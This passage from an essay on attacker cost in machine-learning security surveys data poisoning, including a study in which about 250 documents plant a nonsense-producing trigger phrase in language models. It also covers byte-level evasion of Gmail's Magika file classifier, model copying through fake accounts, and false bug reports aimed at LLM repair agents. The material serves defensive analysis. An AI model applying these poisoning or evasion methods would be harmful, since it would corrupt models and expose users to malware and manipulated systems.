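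Google sees only what happens on its own services, so it would miss a group that trained a surrogate model on private computers. But its observations agree with the record of campaigns described earlier, in which about half of the campaigns that began with tailored phishing emails used no software flaw.

A government's budget is large but finite, and skilled people are probably scarcer than money. A specialist who spends six months attacking a face-recognition model can't spend that time breaking into phones. Governments also have options that criminals lack, such as ordering a domestic company to hand over data. An army that wants to hide its aircraft from image-recognition software could compute a pattern to paint on them, but it could also use hangars or inflatable decoys, which also work against human analysts. A gradient-based attack makes the most sense when the machine-learning system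 is the only obstacle and nothing simpler gets past it.

People sometimes use gradient-based attacks even when they can't make money from them. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong thing. An altered picture of a dog, for example, might teach a model something about cats. The program computes the alterations on a surrogate model, and its makers counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. The researchers had already covered the fixed cost of developing the attack, and the artists wanted to deter companies from using their work without permission. It is unclear whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model, but it shows that many people will use a gradient-based attack if it comes in a convenient tool and they care about the result.

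### Why is profitable poisoning so hard to find?

By contrast, poisoning training data can be cheap, but hardly anyone seems to profit from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined large image collections that consist of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a collection has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put up different images. The researchers calculated that in 2022, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

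An attacker may need to control even less of the training data, because the number of poisoned documents required doesn't necessarily grow with the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data that included documents designed to make them produce nonsense after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough for every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

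Yet Carlini and his co-authors looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains for this purpose and found none. One possible reason is that the $60 pays only for placing the data. To make money, the attacker also needs a developer to download the data and train a model on it. The effect has to survive filtering and later training, the model has to end up in a product, and the product has to do something that benefits the attacker.

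Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a developer uses the data, a 50% chance that the effect survives filtering, a 20% chance that it survives later training, and a 5% chance that the product gives the attacker a way to profit. The attack then pays off once in 400 attempts on average. If the $60 for domain names were the whole cost, a success would have to bring in $24,000 to break even, which many criminals might consider a reasonable gamble. But if designing the attack also took $20,000 of a specialist's time, a success would have to bring in about $8 million, of which only $24,000 would cover the domain names.

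Delay makes poisoning a training set even riskier for the attacker. A phisher learns within hours whether a page gets past a detector, so he can quickly drop methods that don't work. Someone who poisons a training set may wait a year for the model to appear, and may never find out why the attack failed. He could instead put instructions on a web page for AI assistants to read, or send customers a link that makes an assistant remember his company. Both methods can produce results the same day because they act on models already in use.

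The attack demonstrated with 250 documents also had no obvious buyer. Making a model produce nonsense might appeal to a saboteur or an extortionist, but it doesn't itself bring in any money. An attacker who wanted the model to recommend a fraudulent investment or write insecure code might need more documents, and would still need a way to profit from the result.

Poisoning looks more attractive to an attacker when a system keeps learning from its users and quickly shows the result. In the attack on Community Notes described earlier, fake accounts cast ratings that changed whether a fact-check appeared. The attacker could see whether the ratings had worked, and a political campaign or a company with a bad reputation might value the outcome. The same applies to spam filters that learn from user reports. A low cost is more worrying when the attacker gets quick feedback and has a clear way to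 benefit.

Some profitable poisoning may have gone unnoticed. A model that slightly favours one brand of headphones may not make anyone suspicious, and tracing the preference to a few hundred documents among billions would be very hard.

### Thirteen bytes to get past part of Gmail's defences

Attackers can also obtain gradients cheaply. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025 by a team mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, describes how to make Magika misidentify a file. A malicious PDF might then go to a scanner designed for Windows programs, which is less likely to recognise the threat.

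Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same version. An attacker could therefore download the exact model and compute gradients without building a surrogate. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, and the gradients showed which of them most influenced its answer. The researchers tried different values for those bytes, but only in places such as comments, where a change wouldn't break the file. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

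Changing 13 bytes wasn't enough to get malware through Gmail. Gmail blocked files whose names ended in ".exe" and appeared to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers had to remove the ending from the file's name. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products didn't detect and altered it so that older file-identification tools would misidentify it. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it opened on a computer running Ubuntu. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the file's ending first, which many people wouldn't do.

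This was one successful demonstration and did not measure the attack's success rate against Gmail. But it contradicts the general claim that attackers lack the access needed to compute gradients. A company that publishes its model removes much of the attacker's fixed cost. The attack still required the expertise to combine several tricks, and the team included specialists in both adversarial attacks and file formats.

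#### Google's response

The researchers first tested a defense in which Gmail would use a separately trained copy of Magika and keep it private. Against that copy, an attack that used one surrogate model and changed 10 bytes worked only 35% of the time. But an attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Training the model to resist altered files made it less accurate on ordinary ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when it was trained to resist changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it was trained to resist changes of 15.

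The chosen defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. More rounds would hide the input better but make it harder for the model to recognise anything. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models and changed 50 bytes succeeded against this defence only about 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

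The rise from 13 to 50 bytes matters little to the attacker, because most common file formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning of the file. More importantly, the attacker now has to train hundreds of models instead of downloading one, and the attack usually fails anyway.

An attacker who obtained the defence's secret key could still compute gradients directly, and one who could send enough queries might not need gradients. The protected model also makes mistakes when someone changes many bytes at random. That attack is much simpler, so an attacker concerned about cost would probably try it first.

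### Displacement

When a defender closes one route, some attackers move to another route or another victim. After Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

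Alibaba lost some accounts to the defence but continued to get the same product, while Zhipu had to accept a substitute for the model it wanted. The agencies advise US companies, among other things, to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, which lowers the attackers' return instead of raising their cost. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies already check the answers' quality to detect such countermeasures.

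Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that closing every route to copying would set Chinese AI companies back only temporarily, because Chinese suppliers would start producing the data that these companies now copy. Independent AI companies would suffer most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The forecast of new suppliers is plausible because producing data is already an established business in the United States.

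Displacement can even increase the harm. In the invented example of three routes past a phishing detector, a phisher earns $20 for each page that gets through. On 1,000 pages, he makes a profit of $5,300 with hand edits or $4,000 with a search that uses repeated queries, and he loses $5,000 with the gradient route. Suppose the detector learns to recognise most hand edits, and their success rate falls from 30% to 5%.

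| Situation, for 1,000 pages | Best route | Profit | Pages that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | Hand edits | $5,300 | 300 |
| Hand edits work 5% of the time | Query search | $4,000 | 600 |
| Each query search also costs $12 | Hand edits | $300 | 50 |

The first improvement cuts the phisher's profit by a quarter but doubles the number of pages that reach victims, because he switches from hand edits to the query search. He had avoided the search because of its cost, even though it works better. The second improvement raises the cost of each search from $5 to $12 and reduces the number of pages that reach victims to 50. A phisher who couldn't afford the $3,000 needed to set up a query search would have kept using hand edits after the first improvement, so the total effect depends on how many phishers can afford to switch.

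Both improvements also lower the number of pages above which the gradient route is the best choice, from 2,125 to about 1,366. A phisher with 1,500 pages would now use gradients, although the tool costs the same and works no better than before.

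## What attacker cost implies for defence and research

According to premise 5, defenders and researchers should focus on attacks that are both likely and damaging. Attacker cost helps them estimate only the likelihood. A defender who knew exactly which attacks were coming would still have to work out how much harm each would do and whether stopping it was worth the money.

### From attacker cost to a decision

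Security designers often imagine an attack, simulate it, and build a countermeasure if the simulated attack does serious harm. Apruzzese and colleagues think this can waste money on attacks that nobody will attempt. In their procedure, outlined in the background section, the designer estimates an attack's likelihood from the attacker's gain and cost, then its risk from that likelihood and the damage it would do, and then weighs the risk against the cost of a countermeasure.

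An attack is very likely when its gain is high and its cost is low, and unlikely when the reverse is true. A cheap countermeasure against a high risk is worth building, but an expensive one against a low risk isn't. The other combinations are harder to judge.

A hypothetical bank expects 200 phishing pages with blurred logos to reach its customers each month. Each page does $500 of damage, for a total of $100,000. The bank also expects one surrogate-based attack a year that does $50,000 of damage, or about $4,200 a month. Better logo recognition that stops half the blurred pages would save the bank $50,000 a month. A model that always stops the surrogate-based attack would save only about $4,200 a month, even though one such attack does 100 times as much damage as one blurred page.

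The result also depends on whose damage counts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a vendor whose detector misses some ransomware. If the customer pays the ransom, the vendor may lose almost nothing, because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses, the vendor may even earn money by helping with the recovery. A vendor that counts only its own losses will therefore defend less than its customers would like.

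Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, estimate risk in dollars instead of using the rough categories. They simulate many possible years with different attack frequencies and losses. For a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, they estimate an average loss of about $1.6 million a year, with a small chance of far more. But this average depends on the assumed attack frequency, and hardly anyone has measured how often attacks on machine learning happen. If attacks were ten times rarer, the average loss would be about $160,000 a year.

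#### Comparing a defence with the right cost

A defence can cost more than the attack and still be worth having. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) studies systems in which a language model reads bug reports and repairs the software. An attacker can submit a false report that causes the system to make the software less secure. Writing a false report cost about $0.0003. The best screening method cost $0.0027 per report, about nine times as much, and caught only 47% of the false reports.

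The repair costs $0.87 per report, so screening adds just 0.3%. If one report in 1,000 is malicious, the defender pays about $5.70 for each one caught, ignoring false alarms. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm an insecure repair would do. The defender does not have to match the attacker's cost of $0.0003, which matters because it lets him send many reports.

Attacker cost is more directly useful for choosing between defences. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from unnamed language models. An attacker can train a program to recognise the model he wants to promote, then vote for it. Training costs about $440 and voting costs almost nothing, so the researchers compare defences by how much they add to the attacker's costs. Spread over 10,000 votes, the $440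 comes to 4.4 cents per vote. A defence that makes every vote or account more expensive is harder to get around, because the attacker can't spread that cost. Selvam and colleagues found that accounts make up most of the cost of manipulating fact-checks, and they similarly use this to decide which defences look promising.

### When does a robust model pay?

A model made robust to attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) work out how common attacks must be to justify using one.

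Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. The attack share is p, an ordinary error costs c_n, and an error caused by an attacker costs c_a. Raff and his co-authors assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. In their equation, the robust model is wrong equally often on attacks and on other inputs. The expected losses per input are then

$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

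$$\text{robust: } c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The robust model has the lower loss when the damage it prevents exceeds the cost of its extra mistakes:

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n(1-p)\,z$$

Solving for the attack share gives

$$p > \frac{c_n z}{c_a(A-z) + c_n z}$$

This result follows from the paper's starting equation, though the simplified version omits one z. With an ordinary accuracy of 95%, the break-even attack shares are as follows.

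| Cost of an attacker-caused error, relative to an ordinary error | Robust model loses 1 point of accuracy | Robust model loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 times | 0.11% | 0.55% |
| 100 times | 0.011% | 0.056% |

The answer depends mostly on how much an attacker-caused error costs relative to an ordinary one. If they cost the same and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, which few would manage. If an attacker-caused error costs 100 times as much, a robust model could get more than half of all inputs wrong and still have the lower expected loss. No email provider would accept such a filter, so the formula shouldn't be the only basis for the choice.

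Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, while accepting that an error caused by an attacker can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. Their example is a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court can recover it, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

#### Which attacks count towards the share?

The phishing study described earlier suggests roughly 200 deliberately altered pages among hundreds of thousands of inputs, or between about 0.02% and 0.1%. At a cost ratio of 100, this range includes the break-even rate of 0.056%. But only attacks that the robust model would stop should count towards that rate. The attackers in the study blurred, cropped or removed logos, and a model trained to resist tiny pixel changes might not recognise a page without a logo.

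The formula also exaggerates the benefit if some attacks would have failed anyway. If attacks succeed at a rate s against the ordinary model and r against the robust one, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_n z}{c_a(s-r)}$$

With a cost ratio of 100, a loss of 5 points, and success rates of 30% and 10%, the break-even attack share rises from 0.056% to 0.25%. If the robust model does not lower the attack's success rate, no attack share justifies using it.

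Robust training adds a fixed cost. Raff and colleagues report that it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose it raises the training cost from $10,000 to $1 million. Suppose also that 0.1% of inputs are attacks, and that an error costs $100 if an attacker caused it and $1 otherwise. A robust model that loses 5 points of accuracy then saves about 4 cents per input, so it needs about 25 million inputs to recover the extra training cost. A large email provider would process that many quickly, but a small company might never do so.

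#### Attackers who switch

The break-even calculation treats the attack share as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. In the example above, 10,000 inputs include ten attacks. The robust model prevents $900 of damage from them, but its extra mistakes cost about $500, so it saves about $400. If 45% of the attackers switch to a method it doesn't stop, the saving disappears.

Attackers might also give up when they meet a robust model. Its owner would then measure an attack share near zero and might wrongly conclude that the defence was unnecessary. The relevant share is the one the system would face without it.

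Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of a system's decisions by hand to estimate the largest share of inputs that could be attacks. If about 5,400 sampled inputs contained no attack, the company could be 95% confident that the share was below 0.056%. About 56 inputs with no attack would rule out a share above 5.3% with the same confidence. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack, which even the researchers who studied phishing pages had trouble doing.

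### Four categories of attack

Raff and colleagues sort attacks into four categories, by type and by the attacker's knowledge, to decide which might justify a robust model.

- Realistic attacks have a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, so a robust model would help.
- Unrealistic attacks are unlikely unless the defender has been negligent.
- Solvable attacks could happen, but other tools handle them well.
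- Impractical attacks need so much information that they would cost too much.

| Attack | No knowledge | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model extraction or recovery of training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

The table describes an average company and is based on the authors' judgement, not measured frequencies. They argue that someone with full knowledge of a system has probably broken into the company already and has easier ways to do harm. For example, an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of subtly altering the scan.

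Even for realistic attacks, defenders would try other measures before building a robust model. A company can require a credit card before anyone can query the model, add hand-written rules, or retrain regularly so that an attacker's preparation loses its value. Against poisoning, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later change. Someone could still submit bad examples before the company signs them, but the company could return to an older, clean version of the data.

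They apply this reasoning to eight published cases. Preventing the Chinese tax fraud, for instance, required a better identity check, such as registration in person, more than a better face-recognition model. But against the Cylance bypass, they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable options, because anyone could buy the antivirus product and study it at home.

That case is hard to reconcile with calling all full-knowledge attacks impractical. So is Magika, the file classifier that Google published and also used in Gmail. The cost of full knowledge to an attacker depends on what the company releases, so the last column of the table should apply only to models that stay on the company's servers.

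Raff and colleagues' treatment of model extraction is also out of date. They ask why a thief wouldn't simply build his own model, but the campaigns against Claude show that some companies would rather copy, at least in part. The main tool they propose, differential privacy, adds randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one training record. That protects people whose data is in the training set, but it doesn't stop a competitor from collecting millions of good answers and using them.

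Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route as companies improve their ordinary security, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan.

### How much access do attackers have?

Attacks that require full access to a model should be rare if few outsiders have that access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1%, about 11 people, described a system that would allow evasion with full access to the model. The share rose to 34.6% for evasion that doesn't need full access. Outsiders could access training data in 6.6% of cases.

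They also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Evasion attacks that need it | Extraction attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
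| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% of the sample didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the numbers of queries that are least common in practice. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which make up about 24% of the sample. An attack that needed only a handful would work on up to 44%. Reducing the number of queries makes more systems vulnerable, but existing attacks are more realistic than a row-by-row comparison suggests.

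The 4.1% figure probably understates how many attackers could use gradients, because nearly half of the respondents adapt models made by someone else. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate.

The survey's sample isn't random, most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and only 13.7% worked in cybersecurity. Respondents answered in 2023, before many of today's AI agents existed, and could report only the access they knew about. The survey is better evidence that researchers often assume attackers have too much access than for any exact percentage.

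Respondents who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suspect that access depends more on the business model or the application. If so, a company may expose its model to thousands of queries without having compared the benefit with the risk.

### What researchers could do differently

People who take attacker cost seriously have proposed several changes to research.

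- Report labour and money. In the review of 88 papers, even those that measured cost often overlooked human time and expertise. Researchers should give hours and dollars separately, so that readers can recalculate the total when wages or AI prices change.
- Compare each new attack with the simplest one that reaches the same goal. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that an attacker with little knowledge and a very sophisticated method may be as unrealistic as one who knows everything. If a gradient-based attack works 80% of the time, readers need to know whether cropping the logo works 20% or 75% of the time.
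- Test whole systems. Only a fifth of the 88 papers experimented on real ones. In a talk, Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, urged researchers to attack and defend real content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Companies could help by publishing outlines of their systems or inviting outsiders to test them.
- Study defences against attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues think reviewers shouldn't reject such work merely because a stronger attacker is conceivable.
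- Obtain field data, such as company logs and random checks of decisions. Without it, nobody can estimate the attack share.

Defences that assume the attacker has limited knowledge are controversial because some stop working once the attacker learns about them. One reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker can only send queries, but not that he will never find out how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them and queries don't reveal them. The secret key in Gmail's file classifier seems to meet these conditions much better than an unpublished design does.

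Researchers have little incentive to make these changes. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by more than two to one. Zhang argues that an attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to survive every attack they can think of. The count depends on which reviews Zhang chose, since a review of one kind of attack naturally cites many attack papers, and several large AI conferences published more defences than attacks. Still, the difference in standards is plausible, and it would discourage the comparisons listed above, since a researcher who shows that a blurred logo works as well as his new algorithm makes his own paper harder to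 publish.

### The case for studying expensive attacks

#### Full-knowledge tests as an upper limit

A forecast based on cost covers only attacks that somebody has thought of and priced. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys. A defence that survives this test should also stop attackers who know less, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet, whereas one tested only against a weak attacker may still fail against others.

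Random testing can't replace testing that searches for failures as an attacker would. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

However, the limit holds only for the kinds of change tested. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that resisting small changes doesn't imply resisting realistic attacks, so a model that passes the test may still accept a page with a cropped logo. A weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many defences appeared to work because they disrupted the gradients that the attacks used, but failed when someone attacked them in another way.

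For language models, the limit is weaker still. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people writing prompts by hand find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A language model that withstands a gradient-based attack may therefore fail against a cheaper attack written by hand.

I think full-knowledge tests are worth running where they are affordable, because a company that finds out how badly its detector might fail can still decide to spend its money on vetting accounts instead of making the model robust.

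#### Costs that fall before a defence is ready

Attack costs can change faster than companies rebuild their systems. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that mass attackers can't afford to study each victim, so they favour methods such as ransomware, which works because nearly everyone values their own files. A language model can read a victim's documents and look for something more valuable, such as material for blackmail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also predicts that AI agents will lower the marginal cost of customised attacks. The distinction between mass and targeted attackers may then matter much less.

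AI can also replace some of the expertise needed to attack models. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against altered images. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 implemented in researchers' own code. Agents have become far better at programming since then, so they could probably break more of these defences now.

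Attackers may stop preferring simple attacks even if AI makes those cheaper too. In the invented comparison of three routes past a phishing detector, gradients became the best choice above 2,125 pages. If AI cut the fixed cost of every route by 90%, gradients would become the best choice above about 213 pages. They would still have the highest fixed cost, but many more phishers could profitably use them.

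A cost estimate is better if it includes how the cost will change over time. Suppose a tool costs $20,000, its price halves every six months, and a typical attacker can spend $500. He will be able to afford it in about two years and eight months. If the defence takes three years to build, work should start now, even though nobody is using the attack yet. If it takes a month, the company can wait and watch prices. The estimate also needs a review date, which in 2026 should probably be months away rather than years.

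#### Research that isn't about present threats

Some researchers attack models to learn how they work. If an invisible change to a picture makes a model mistake a cat for guacamole, the model has learned something other than what people see in the picture. This result is interesting even if no criminal could profit from it. Rando and colleagues add that small, well-defined problems let researchers measure progress. They doubt that anyone can secure language models in general while the much simpler problem of small image changes remains largely unsolved.

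The main advocates of counting costs accept research that aims at scientific understanding. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and Raff and colleagues call the scientific questions fundamentally important. They object to papers that present a laboratory result as an urgent threat. Rando and colleagues propose that researchers state whether each paper aims at real-world security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A paper aimed at understanding would then need no estimate of attacker cost, but a company shouldn't use it to set a security budget.

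I'm less convinced that companies must wait for researchers to solve the simple problem. A bank, for example, can delay a suspicious payment without a theory of image recognition. But where the model's decision is final, basic research may be the only way to get a good defence.

### Sorting four attacks

The table applies premise 5 to four attacks described earlier. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

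| Attack | Likelihood | Damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-edited phishing pages | Very high | Low per page, high in total | Defend now |
| Copying a language model through fake accounts | Very high for leading developers, low for most companies | High for the developer | Defend now if the model is worth copying |
| Gradient-based evasion of a published file classifier | Low for mass crime, higher for targeted attacks | High for a chosen victim | Use cheap defences |
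| Poisoning a web-scale training set for profit | Low | Uncertain, possibly very high | Take cheap precautions and watch for change |

Phishing is the first priority because attackers already use tricks to get phishing pages past detection, and each attempt costs them little. Better logo recognition and faster human review address the current tricks. The defender should also check which route phishers would take next, because blocking only the cheapest route can increase the number of pages that get through.

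For a leading AI developer, copying deserves similar attention, and making accounts harder to replace is likely to help more than making the model robust. A company with an ordinary spam filter can mostly ignore copying, because few competitors would pay to copy the filter.

The attack on Magika would rank low by likelihood alone, but the defence Google chose added less than a microsecond per file, so even a small risk could justify it. A robust version of the model was much harder to justify because it would have lowered accuracy by at least two points.

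Poisoning is the hardest attack to rank. Nobody has found a clear case of criminals profiting from a poisoned web-scale training set, but removing the effect could mean repeating a training run that costs millions of dollars. If the people compiling an image dataset recorded a cryptographic hash of each image, anyone downloading it later could tell whether an image had been replaced, for example by an attacker who bought an expired domain. The hashes wouldn't catch images that were malicious from the start.
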